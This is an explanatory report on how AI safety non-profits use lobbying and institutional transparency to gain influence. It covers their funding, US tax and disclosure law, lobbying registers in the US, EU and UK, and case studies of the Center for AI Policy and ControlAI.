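# Lobbying and institutional transparency as routes to influence and credibility for AI safety organisations

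## What are AI safety organisations, and why might lobbying or openness win them influence?

AI safety organisations are non-profits that research or campaign to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI systems helping people commit crimes on a large scale or escaping human control. The term does not cover safety teams inside AI companies. AI safety organisations hold no public office and do not run the companies that build the most capable models. To change how anyone develops AI, they need other people to act, and those people will act only if they take the organisations seriously.

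Some AI safety organisations try to gain influence by lobbying, others by opening their finances and decisions to outsiders, and many by doing both.

AI safety is a small field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from roughly 400 in 2022. The analysis appeared on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning and supplies much of the field's money and staff. The total is rough and includes government bodies such as the European AI Office and teams inside companies such as Anthropic, but omits some non-profits. Only nine of the organisations, with 79 staff between them, are labelled "advocacy".

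### The organisations and who pays for them

Research institutes study where AI is heading and how to make it safer. Epoch AI, for instance, gathers data on trends in AI and builds tests of what models can do. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more. The largest was $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. The page also lists clients and partners, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European AI Office. Epoch AI does not lobby or make policy recommendations.

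Evaluators examine AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. One evaluator, METR, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Nearly all of its funding comes from foundations and individual donors, with a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. However, AI companies do give it a large amount of free access to their models.

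Think tanks turn research into proposals for governments, and usually rely on philanthropic grants. One of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had about 40 staff in the 2025 count, more than any other non-profit on the list of policy and advocacy bodies. It also trains people for careers in AI policy. The distinction between think tanks and research institutes is not sharp, and some organisations are both.

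Lobbying groups press for particular laws. One such group is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Brad Carson, a former US congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded in late 2023. It is a 501(c)(4), a US legal form that allows unlimited lobbying. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and several individuals among the group's supporters, but gives no amounts. The group refuses money from for-profit corporations and sources outside the United States.

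Grassroots campaigns recruit ordinary people to march, write to politicians and spread the word. One of them, PauseAI, wants to halt the building of the most powerful AI systems until someone knows how to keep them safe. PauseAI's *Legal Information* describes a Dutch foundation with an unpaid board, funded by donations, merchandise and grants. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation that both campaigns and funds others, records a $200,000 grant to PauseAI's American counterpart in *PauseAI US* (2026). PauseAI's British branch drew roughly 1,000 people to a London demonstration on 21 November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026). Gates, who founded a grassroots group and so has a stake in the question, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots groups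 have less money than the rest of the field.

Different types of organisation often act together. In a letter of 16 September 2026 on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), twenty organisations asked the US Senate for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. They also asked for mandatory independent audits of AI models and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. The signatories included the research non-profit FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute, and older consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, but not Epoch AI or METR.

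### Lobbying, openness and credibility

That letter was lobbying, which means trying to influence a specific law or official decision by contacting the people who make it, or by urging the public to contact them. Advocacy is broader and covers any effort to change public or official decisions. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that interviewed about 30 people working on AI safety, mostly in Britain, counts public education and written policy recommendations as advocacy, but warns that the word "advocacy" can put people off. A think-tank report that recommends a licensing rule is therefore advocacy, and it becomes part of a lobbying effort when someone takes it to a minister's office and asks for the rule.

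Institutional transparency means publishing who funds an organisation, how it spends the money, how it makes decisions and where it has failed. The Future of Life Institute has independent accountants audit its books every year, publishes its US tax return and keeps an entry in the European Union's register of lobbyists. These documents deal mainly with money, so a group could publish all of them without revealing how it picks its projects or which ones failed.

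An organisation is accountable when someone outside it can demand an explanation and penalise it. Publishing information is not enough. A foundation that can refuse next year's grant holds a group to account, but a stranger who reads the group's tax return does so only if they can bring the matter to someone with that kind of power. Publication and accountability can overlap, as with PauseAI, which has a Dutch tax status that lets its donors deduct their gifts and which it could lose if it stopped publishing certain information.

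Credibility is an audience's belief that a source is both competent and honest, so the same source can be credible to one audience and not to another. An audience may also credit a source with only one of these qualities. For example, people may trust a volunteer's sincerity but doubt their grasp of machine learning, or respect a lobbyist's expertise but wonder who pays for it.

### Four audiences

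Legislators and their staff handle dozens of subjects and have little time for any of them. They want information they can use quickly, from people who will not embarrass them. They also care who they are associated with. In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay on AI safety money in American politics, Leicht imagines a candidate on the unorthodox right who would listen to a donor worried about AI, but not if that donor had roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might welcome the same warnings but refuse to deal with any group tied to AI companies.

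Donors want signs that their money achieves something, but they disagree about what it should achieve. Among people likely to give in the next few years, Leicht finds some who favour nationalising the AI companies and others who regard the companies as responsible stewards. Donors may also differ over openness, with some insisting on full accounts from an organisation and others preferring to give quietly.

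AI safety organisations have trouble getting the public's attention. BlueDot Impact notes that most people in Britain say they are concerned about AI but far fewer treat it as a priority, and that insider terms such as "catastrophic risks" do not help. Interviewees recommended concrete examples and a more hopeful story. But a slogan simple enough to draw people to a march could make a cautious legislator who wants detail less willing to meet the organisation behind it.

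Evaluators need access to models and to information about how they are built, and AI companies control both. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but a company can decline to take part in the next one. The signatories of the September letter told senators that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules" on public safety. That language may appeal to a sceptical senator but put off a company deciding whom to let inspect an unreleased model. Organisations that work closely with the companies run the opposite risk, since voters may think the companies have captured them.

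### How lobbying is supposed to work

In the usual account, a lobbyist first gets a meeting with a legislator's staff. If the briefing proves accurate and useful, the staff call back when they have another question. After enough of these exchanges, they show the lobbyist a draft bill and ask for comments, some of which end up in the text.

A group without votes or campaign money to offer may still get a first meeting with a busy legislative office if it can do useful work for that office. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists mostly give free labour to legislators who already agree with them, such as policy analysis, a speech, a draft amendment or a count of likely votes. Older theories held that lobbyists either trade campaign contributions for votes or change legislators' minds with information.

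Their model treats a legislator's time like a household's fixed budget, so an hour spent on one subject can't be spent on another. Suppose an office has 100 hours a month and spends 10 of them on AI (the figures are hypothetical). If a lobbyist provides research that saves the staff 10 hours, and the legislator's priorities stay the same, the office now has the equivalent of 110 hours and spends 11 of them on AI. The lobbyist's help adds only one hour of work on AI, and the other nine go to farm policy, housing and other subjects. An office that already spent half its time on AI would add five hours. A lobbyist therefore gains most by helping the legislators who already care most about the issue.

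Less of a lobbyist's help is diverted to other work when the help depends on the office's own effort. If the lobbyist offers an hour of drafting for every hour that staff spend on an AI bill, ten hours of staff time produce twenty hours of work, which may encourage the office to put in more. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant and think it resembles real lobbying more closely than unconditional help does, because only a legislator can introduce an amendment or bargain with colleagues.

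The theory is encouraging for AI safety organisations in one respect, because it predicts that legislators will give access to like-minded public interest groups that supply good analysis, even if those groups can't help them win re-election. It also explains why honesty should matter so much. An office that relies on someone else's research has no time to redo it, and Hall and Deardorff write that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill.

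The theory also implies that free help has no effect on opponents and little on undecided legislators. If a group has no allies in the legislature, someone must first persuade a few legislators to care, which Hall and Deardorff regard as a less common kind of lobbying. A reputation also takes time to build. Leicht describes people in Washington as suspicious of newcomers and thinks a new organisation needs a track record, senior staff whom people there already trust, and messages it has had time to test.

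### How openness is supposed to work

The simplest argument for openness is that outsiders can check what a group tells them. Epoch AI's list of partners, for example, shows that it developed FrontierMath, its test of mathematical ability, in a project with OpenAI, so readers can look harder at the scores of OpenAI's models. METR's account of its free tokens serves a similar purpose. These disclosures help sceptics see where to look for problems, though they don't prove that the research is sound. If sceptics look and find nothing wrong, trust should grow, but this assumes that someone does look.

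A second argument for openness applies even to people who never read the documents. Economists use the term "costly signal" for an act that reveals something about whoever performs it, because others would lose too much by doing the same. In a hypothetical case, donors cannot tell a well-run organisation from a badly run one. Either can publish its full accounts and its reasons for major decisions. Publishing costs $20,000, and donors reward it with an extra $100,000 a year. If readers discover something damaging, the organisation loses $200,000 in gifts, and the chance of that is 10% for the well-run organisation and 60% for the badly run one.

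| | Well-run group | Badly run group |
|---|---|---|
| Extra donations | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Cost of publishing | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Expected loss from damaging discoveries | −$20,000 | −$120,000 |
| Net effect | +$60,000 | −$40,000 |

Only the well-run group gains by publishing, so a donor who understands this can infer from publication that a group is well run. This holds only if the reward for publishing falls between the two groups' costs, $40,000 and $140,000. With a reward of $150,000 both groups would publish, and with one of $30,000 neither would, so donors could not tell them apart. The signal also disappears if each group can choose what to reveal, because an annual report full of successes costs a bad organisation no more than a good one.

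Openness might also change how staff behave. If they expect outsiders to read the reasons for a grant or a hiring decision, they have an incentive to write those reasons down and to drop choices that would look indefensible once published. But the same expectation could make them write defensively, or settle awkward questions in unrecorded phone calls and publish a cleaned-up account afterwards.

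### What could go wrong

Lobbying may make research look partisan. Readers who know that an organisation wants a bill to pass may discount any finding that supports the bill, however careful the work. Epoch AI does not lobby, so that it can offer data without an agenda. It will estimate how many developers a proposed rule would cover, and even point out that the rule must change if legislators want to keep that number small, but it will not recommend the rule and leaves lobbying to other groups.

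How well this division of labour protects the researchers depends on whether audiences notice it. Epoch AI, a data institute, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group, both list Coefficient Giving as a donor, so anyone who compares the two pages can connect them. Leicht argues that a tight cluster of funders and organisations is easy for opponents to point at, raise money against and attack in advertisements.

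Disclosure may therefore help an organisation's opponents. In the numerical example, suppose hostile campaigners would use the well-run group's donor list to do it $70,000 worth of harm. Disclosure would then turn its $60,000 gain into a $10,000 loss, so it would stay silent. Donors who took that silence as a sign of bad management would misjudge it.

Secrecy also has disadvantages, though. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* accepts that openness gives critics material to use against a group as well as letting the public check on it. The article still criticises an AI safety group for concealing its donors while demanding openness from AI companies, arguing that the concealment weakens the group's own attacks on its opponents. A group deciding whether to publish information therefore has to guess how likely its critics are to find it anyway,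 and how much worse the group would look if they found it first.

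## What does the law let them do, and what must they disclose?

A US organisation's legal form determines how far it may lobby and much of what it must publish. The two main forms, named after paragraphs of the tax code, are the 501(c)(3), a charity, and the 501(c)(4), an advocacy group. Some groups also work with a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

| | Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
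|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Limited | Taxed | Unlimited | Not its purpose |
| Election campaigning | Banned | Banned | Allowed, but not as main activity | Unlimited, if independent of candidates |
| Tax-deductible gifts | Yes | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Donors' names public | No | Yes, for large gifts | No | Yes, above $200 a year |

### Charities

*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains the rules to members of Congress. Public charities draw their money from many sources, while private foundations draw on only a few and face stricter limits. Neither may support or oppose a candidate for office, and a charity can lose its tax exemption for any amount of campaigning.

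A charity may still host a debate for all the candidates or publish a guide to their views. However, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, can treat a guide as biased if it covers only the issues the charity cares about. An AI safety charity would therefore take a risk by comparing candidates on AI alone. Its staff can campaign as private individuals, as long as the charity doesn't pay for the campaigning or let them use its publications for it.

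Since 1934, the law has required that lobbying be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, but it does not define "substantial". Judges consider how much time and money the charity spends on lobbying and how important lobbying is to its purpose. Chung notes that courts have accepted lobbying that took between 5% and 20% of a charity's spending, though no percentage is decisive.

Tax law also defines "lobbying" more narrowly than usual. It covers attempts to influence legislation, including referendums and Senate votes on nominees, but not contact with a government agency about a regulation. Non-partisan research doesn't count either, nor does testimony that a committee has officially requested. A charity's researchers could spend all year advising the Commerce Department on a safety standard for AI models without lobbying in this sense, but they would be lobbying if they asked a senator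 to vote for a bill containing the same standard.

### The 501(h) spending test

Most public charities can swap the vague standard for fixed limits by filing a form with the IRS. The limits, under section 501(h) of the tax code, depend on how much a charity spends each year on its charitable purposes. For a charity that spends $3 million, the sum works like this:

| Part of annual spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
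|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1,500,000 | 5% | $75,000 |
| **Total: $3,000,000** | | **$300,000** |

The charity could spend its whole $300,000 allowance on approaching legislators directly. It could spend no more than a quarter of the allowance, or $75,000, on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators.

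The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the same rates and a $1 million cap on the allowance, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. The cap on grassroots lobbying is $250,000. Larger charities can therefore devote a smaller share of their spending to lobbying. The limit falls from 10% for a charity that spends $3 million a year to just under 6% at $17 million and 2% at $50 million.

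A charity that exceeds its lobbying limits owes a tax but does not immediately lose its exemption. If the $3 million charity spends $340,000 on lobbying, including $95,000 on grassroots work, it exceeds the overall limit by $40,000 and the grassroots limit by $20,000. It owes a 25% tax on the larger excess, or $10,000. It would lose its exemption only if it normally spent more than 150% of either limit ($450,000 overall or $112,500 on grassroots work), which the IRS generally judges over four years.

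Few charities use the test. Chung cites a 2012 article that put the share at less than 2% of those eligible. The others have no safe figure to plan around, so a cautious board may lobby less than the law allows.

### Why foundation money leans towards research

Private foundations cannot use the spending test. A foundation that spends $100,000 on lobbying owes a $20,000 tax, and another $100,000 if it fails to correct the mistake in time. A manager who knowingly approves the payment can personally owe 5% of it, up to $10,000.

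The same tax applies if a foundation earmarks a grant for lobbying. In a letter to a charity, the IRS (2004) defined earmarking as making a grant with an oral or written agreement that the recipient will use it to lobby. Without such an agreement, a foundation may give general support to a public charity that lobbies. In an example from the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a charity tells a foundation that it lobbies on state mental health laws. The foundation owes no tax even if its grant later pays for that lobbying.

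A foundation's grant for a specific project also can't exceed the part of the project's budget that isn't for lobbying. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI legislation and budgets $100,000 of it for lobbying, a foundation can give up to $400,000, provided it has a signed budget and no reason to doubt it. The foundation doesn't have to ask what other foundations are giving, so two foundations could give $250,000 each and cover the entire project, including the lobbying, without either owing tax.

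A foundation has much less freedom when it funds a 501(c)(4). The grant agreement must forbid spending the money on lobbying, and the foundation must make all reasonable efforts to ensure that the recipient complies. The foundation can pay for an advocacy group's research or public education, but not for its lobbying, which may be the group's main purpose.

These rules make research easier to fund than lobbying, especially for foundations that like to specify what they are paying for. A foundation can commission a particular study of AI licensing, set a deadline and refuse to renew the grant if the work is poor. It can't commission lobbying for a licensing bill. It has to give the charity money for other purposes and let the charity decide whether to lobby.

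But the law only partly explains funders' reluctance to support lobbying. General support grants leave charities a lot of room to lobby, and the charity that wrote to the IRS wanted to correct misconceptions about this. A foundation that refuses to fund any charity that lobbies is more cautious than the tax code requires.

### Advocacy groups and their sister organisations

According to the IRS, a 501(c)(4) may make lobbying its sole or primary activity if the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose, but donors generally can't deduct their gifts to it. For a donor whose deductions save 35 cents on the dollar, a $100,000 gift to a charity costs $65,000, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $100,000.

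These groups can also campaign in elections, as long as campaigning isn't their primary activity. Nobody has precisely defined "primary". The IRS considers how a group uses its money, staff, buildings and volunteers, but the Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* says some aggressive groups treat 49% of spending as the limit. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 and received a record number of public comments. It never finished the rules, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones.

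Many organisations pair a charity with an advocacy group to get the advantages of both. The Supreme Court has approved this arrangement. In the early 1980s, Taxation With Representation sought charity status although lobbying would make up a substantial part of its work. The IRS refused, and the group argued that the refusal violated its freedom of speech. The court ruled against the group in 1983, reasoning that Congress had only declined to subsidise its lobbying, not stopped it from speaking. The court added that the group could lobby as a 501(c)(4) and set up a separate 501(c)(3) to receive tax-deductible gifts for its other work.

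An AI safety organisation built this way might do its research in the charity and send lobbyists to Congress from the advocacy group. The charity cannot freely pass its tax-deductible donations to the advocacy group, because the IRS may treat a gift to a group that lobbies as the charity's own lobbying. A charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying also can't become a 501(c)(4) afterwards.

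Adding a super PAC gives the network a way to spend heavily on elections. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) traces super PACs to two court decisions in 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to buy advertising for or against candidates, provided they acted independently. In *SpeechNow*, an appeals court removed the limits on gifts to committees that pay only for independent spending. The Federal Election Commission's *Registering as a Super PAC* explains that a super PAC cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. It must register within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year.

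### What the annual tax return shows

Most of these non-profits file a yearly return, Form 990, which anyone may read. It shows income, spending, grants and the pay of senior staff. An attachment, Schedule C, covers lobbying and election work. A group that won't release its return faces a penalty of $20 a day, up to $10,000.

Another attachment, Schedule B, covers large donors, usually those who gave at least $5,000. A public charity must name them to the IRS but can black out the names in the public copy. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to give the IRS the names, but it must still report the amounts and keep the names in its own records. Only private foundations have to reveal large donors to the public.

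Readers can sometimes identify the foundations that fund a charity even if it names no donors, because foundations list their grants in their own returns. Individual donors can't be traced this way. A charity's return also omits which legislators it approached, although a subpoena, such as those OpenAI sent to several non-profits in 2025, can require a group to disclose more than the return does.

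### Following a donation

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a 501(c)(4) for its general work, and the group later gives $100,000 to a super PAC, which buys advertisements for a candidate.

The super PAC must report its donors to the FEC. The FEC says a committee's report includes the name, address, employer and occupation of any individual who gives more than $200 in a year. Here the contributor is the 501(c)(4), so the report shows $100,000 from the group. A voter can then look up the group's Form 990, where Schedule C shows the payment to the super PAC and Schedule B shows that somebody gave the group $100,000, but not who.

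The donor's name therefore drops out when the money enters the 501(c)(4). The super PAC can disclose all its contributors without identifying the original donor. This is the usual way to make dark money contributions, meaning political spending whose original donors stay hidden. AI safety groups have used it too. Transformer reported that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors.

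The trail is harder to follow because groups file their returns long after the election. A group that keeps its accounts by calendar year would normally file its 2026 return in May 2027, or that November with an extension.

A 501(c)(4) that buys election advertising itself, rather than through a super PAC, has to name some of its donors. For almost forty years, the FEC required it to name only those who had given more than $200 towards the specific advertising being reported. A federal court struck down that rule in 2018 because it was narrower than the statute (statement by FEC commissioners, 2022). The law still concerns money given for election purposes, so someone who supports the group's general work without mentioning elections can remain anonymous.

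Campaigners for disclosure regard this as a loophole. Campaign Legal Center's *H.R. 1 / S. 1 Disclosure* (2021) argues that wealthy interests use it to buy influence in secret. In the 2009–2010 Congress, the House passed a bill to expose more of these donors. Members have reintroduced it since, but it has not become law. The Constitution also gives donor privacy some protection. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their donors' names, even though the state was supposed to keep them confidential. Chung thinks Congress would have a stronger case than California because it could make disclosure a condition of tax exemption.

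### The US lobbying register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires separate filings regardless of tax status. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the registration thresholds that took effect in January 2025 and still applied in mid-2026. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter.

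The organisation must register only if someone there also meets the legal definition of a lobbyist, which requires making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their working time for the client on lobbying over three months. Suppose ten policy staff each cost $30,000 a quarter and spend 15% of their time lobbying. Their lobbying costs $45,000, nearly three times the spending threshold, but none of them is legally a lobbyist, so the organisation need not register.

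Every quarter, registered groups report the issues and bills they lobbied on, the lobbyists involved, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. They also report their spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A reader can learn that a group lobbied the Senate on an AI bill, but not which senators it met or what it asked them for.

The register also contains little information about who is paying. A group must name any outside organisation that gives more than $5,000 a quarter towards its lobbying and helps to direct that lobbying, but it need not name one that only gives money. Campaigns that urge the public to contact Congress and lobbying of state governments don't count towards the totals.

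In their Lobbying Disclosure Act filings, charities may use the lobbying total they give the IRS, which includes grassroots and state lobbying. Two groups could therefore report the same figure after doing quite different amounts of federal lobbying. The act and tax law also treat contact with government agencies differently. A charity that meets a cabinet secretary about an AI regulation is not lobbying under tax law, but the meeting can count as a lobbying contact under the act.

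Most registered lobbyists seem to report honestly. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, checked a sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94% of all such reports. However, about 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job. GAO isn't required to look for groups that should have registered but didn't, so the audit can't show how much lobbying goes unregistered.

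### Registers in the European Union and Britain

The EU's Transparency Register covers more non-profits. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, it applies to a group's own staff as well as hired lobbyists, and it has no minimum spending threshold. Registration is voluntary in theory, but commissioners and Commission managers may meet only registered lobbyists.

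Non-profits on the EU register must publish their budget and name any funder who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the total. An AI safety group that lobbies in Brussels might have to name a donor it could keep anonymous in Washington. But a group with a budget of €3 million would not have to name someone who gave €250,000, because that is less than 10% of its budget. The register also doesn't cover conversations with junior Commission officials or most lobbying of national governments, whose ministers share the power to pass EU laws.

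Britain's register of consultant lobbyists, which Parliament created in 2014, is much narrower. It covers people who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of a paying client, and only if their business is registered for value added tax. They list their clients every quarter, but not their fees or what they discussed.

An AI safety organisation that sends its own director to see a minister doesn't appear on the British lobbying register, however often the two meet. A consultant who speaks only to members of parliament, ministers' political advisers or ordinary civil servants doesn't appear on it either. Government departments publish separate lists of ministers' meetings with outsiders, which may include the director's visit, usually with only a few words about its purpose.

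## How do AI safety groups lobby, and what have they achieved?

Lobbying registers don't record results, so most public information about what AI safety lobbying achieves comes from the groups themselves, which have an incentive to impress donors. This includes their counts of meetings, briefings, supporters and accepted edits.

### Getting a meeting

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how its staff approached British politicians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third of those they briefed were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

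The staff began with politicians who had already shown an interest in AI. This was slow, and emailing strangers worked better than expected. They kept writing to people who didn't answer, and at the end of each meeting they asked which colleagues to see next.

ControlAI offered politicians a 45-minute briefing. An MP usually has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. The briefing was the kind of free research that Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists giving to their allies, but ControlAI gave much of it to people who were not yet allies.

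The briefings relied heavily on other people's credibility. A campaigner who tells an MP that AI could cause human extinction has to prove it on the spot, and García Martínez admits to lacking the authority to do so. So ControlAI's staff handed over a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. When some politicians suspected the company heads of hyping their products, staff pointed to signatories with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the risks.

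They also brought opinion polls, newspaper articles and a few phrases that a politician could repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built". Then they asked the politicians for public support. García Martínez judges a meeting by whether the politician gives that support, makes an introduction or offers to host an event, because politicians tend to be polite even when they think a meeting wasted their time.

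In Washington, AI safety groups often hire people who already know the offices they want to influence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) named two lobbyists in its third-quarter filing that year. One had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and the other had worked in the White House budget office and for a Senate committee. A federal *Lobbying Report* (2026), apparently filed for the AI Policy Network, lists seven lobbyists. Two are former members of Congress, and the others have worked for politicians of both parties.

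### From a meeting to a bill

Once a legislator is interested, a group can offer model legislation, a complete draft that an office can copy or adapt. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress from 2023 to 2025, drafted a licensing system for advanced AI, with emergency powers for the government and independent auditors to evaluate models. Congress was unlikely to pass anything so ambitious, so the centre also published a yearly plan of smaller measures. In 2025 these were protection for whistleblowers, stronger cybersecurity and a requirement for companies to plan for the risks of their most advanced models.

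If a legislator's office already has its own draft bill, a lobbyist can suggest changes. When the legislator introduces the bill, the group can endorse it, which gives the sponsor another supporter to quote in a press release.

Lobbyists can also ask Congress for funding. The July 2026 report, which appears to be the AI Policy Network's, covers about twenty bills on subjects such as chip exports, whistleblowers and reporting AI incidents. It also covers the 2027 budget, in which the group sought money for research on keeping AI under human control and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. Congress can grant a budget request without creating a regulator or voting on whether AI is dangerous, but it has to approve the money again in later years.

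Open letters give lobbyists signatories to cite, as the 2023 statement did for ControlAI. New ones appear regularly. *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July 2026, two months before the letter from twenty organisations to the Senate. But a letter has to satisfy everyone who signs it. About ten civil society groups, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" on AI, once named no specific risk in a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials who disagreed about one danger would dismiss the whole document. A French group spent two weeks pushing for the submission to name specific risks, then refused to sign and sent its own.

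Lobbyists disagree about how frank to be. ControlAI talks about extinction from the start. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, accepts that better arguments may win over some officials but also recommends policies that serve goals a government already has. For example, a government that cares mainly about national security might pay for a team to test AI models. Whittlestone adds that the benefits must be real, because pretending a safety policy is about something else would be dishonest. A third approach is to prepare detailed proposals now and wait for an incident that makes politicians want them.

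The approaches carry different risks for a group's credibility. A blunt warning can make an unknown group sound eccentric. A group that talks only about cybersecurity may get more meetings, but officials could feel misled if they later learn that its main worry is human extinction.

Some groups also ask the public to contact politicians. ControlAI reports that it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected US officials supporting a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI's American counterpart had at least 15 local groups in 2025 and had held more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. The message count doesn't show how many people wrote, how many messages were form letters or whether anyone in the officials' offices read them.

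### The Center for AI Policy

Few AI safety lobbying groups have left as full a record as the Center for AI Policy. By its own count, it held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It also ran eight briefings on subjects such as education, cybersecurity and jobs, which reached more than 150 staffers, and published a report for each. At a demonstration day in Congress, research teams showed staffers and at least one member, Representative Bill Foster, some of the harm that AI systems could do.

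The meetings were valuable because staffers had so little time for AI. The centre's director, Jason Green-Lowe, estimated that the average staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about it. If that is right, a single half-hour meeting could account for all the time a staffer spent on AI that year, or double it.

Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, counts $483,720 in lobbying spending across the centre's nine filings from December 2023 to early 2025. That comes to roughly $1,200 for each meeting, though the money also paid for other work, and the spending and meeting figures may not cover exactly the same period. The centre used only its own staff as lobbyists.

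A former employee who later wrote about the centre listed these results:

| Reported result | What supports it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Three offices accepted edits to draft bills | The centre's own account | Which bills they were, and whether any became law |
| About a dozen public endorsements of bills | Three sponsors quoted the centre in press releases, and a House committee linked to its endorsements | Whether the endorsements won any votes |
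| A congressman's letter to AI company heads echoed the centre's wording | The centre compared the letter with its candidate questionnaire | Whether he would have written it anyway |

The edits are the strongest evidence of influence, because someone in each office had to read the proposal and change the text. According to the former employee, the edits widened a safety office's powers, protected safety officials' financial independence and gave new authority to agencies able to use it. But most bills never become law, and an edit to a failed bill has no effect unless a later bill copies it.

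The endorsements are easier to check but are weaker evidence. A bill's sponsor gains from quoting a friendly organisation and loses nothing by it. The centre was the only listed endorser of a 2024 bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could mean it spotted an important bill early or that few others thought the bill worth their time.

The former employee concluded that nobody really knows what the centre achieved. It had spent two years building relationships that were meant to produce results later, and it closed before they could.

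### Why did it close?

The centre closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The former employee suggested three reasons why donors had stopped giving enough, and thought the cause was probably a mixture of them.

The first was the centre's own mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funders blamed the closure mainly on problems like these, so the former employee came to give them more weight.

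Funders may also have set the bar for lobbying too high. Some worried that a mediocre group would take up legislators' time that could have gone to a better one. The former employee replied that a good event can make a politician more willing to attend the next, and noted that Foster had gone on to other AI safety events. Funders also feared that clumsy lobbying would make AI safety partisan or lock in a bad law, whereas failed research usually just wastes money. The former employee accepted that this justified some extra caution, but pointed out that AI was becoming a political issue with or without safety groups.

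The third explanation was a bias towards research. The former employee estimated that major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. These funders may have preferred work they knew how to judge. More than ten programmes trained AI safety researchers, but none prepared people to go directly into advocacy. Estimates for AI governance ranged from three to five researchers for each advocate.

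The former employee also roughly estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy, or about $20 million out of $800 million a year, with a 90% confidence range of 1% to 15%. Publicly listed grants suggested a share under 2%, but many gifts are private. The estimate covered only direct lobbying and similar work, not every report that recommends a policy. A low share does not prove bias, since tax law makes it hard for foundations to pay for lobbying.

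The growth of Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that funders were not opposed to lobbying in general. It received a large grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and built a bigger team while the Center for AI Policy was struggling. Another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supported the centre more than once. But the two groups had different messages. Americans for Responsible Innovation works on present-day harms as well as extreme risks, whereas the centre spoke openly about catastrophe and wanted companies to need a licence. Funders may have objected to the centre itself, its message or both, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

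The explanations are also compatible. An organisation with many potential donors can survive a bad round of hiring, but the centre depended on a handful, so any mistake that put off two or three of them could force it to close.

### ControlAI's supporters

By May 2025, about one in three of the politicians García Martínez had met, which would be around 25 people, had agreed to support ControlAI's campaign in public. They acknowledged that AI might cause human extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would endorse such strong wording.

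The numbers then grew quickly. According to ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in just over a year, and more than 110 UK lawmakers recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the briefings may have included politicians outside Britain and some supporters may have signed without a briefing.

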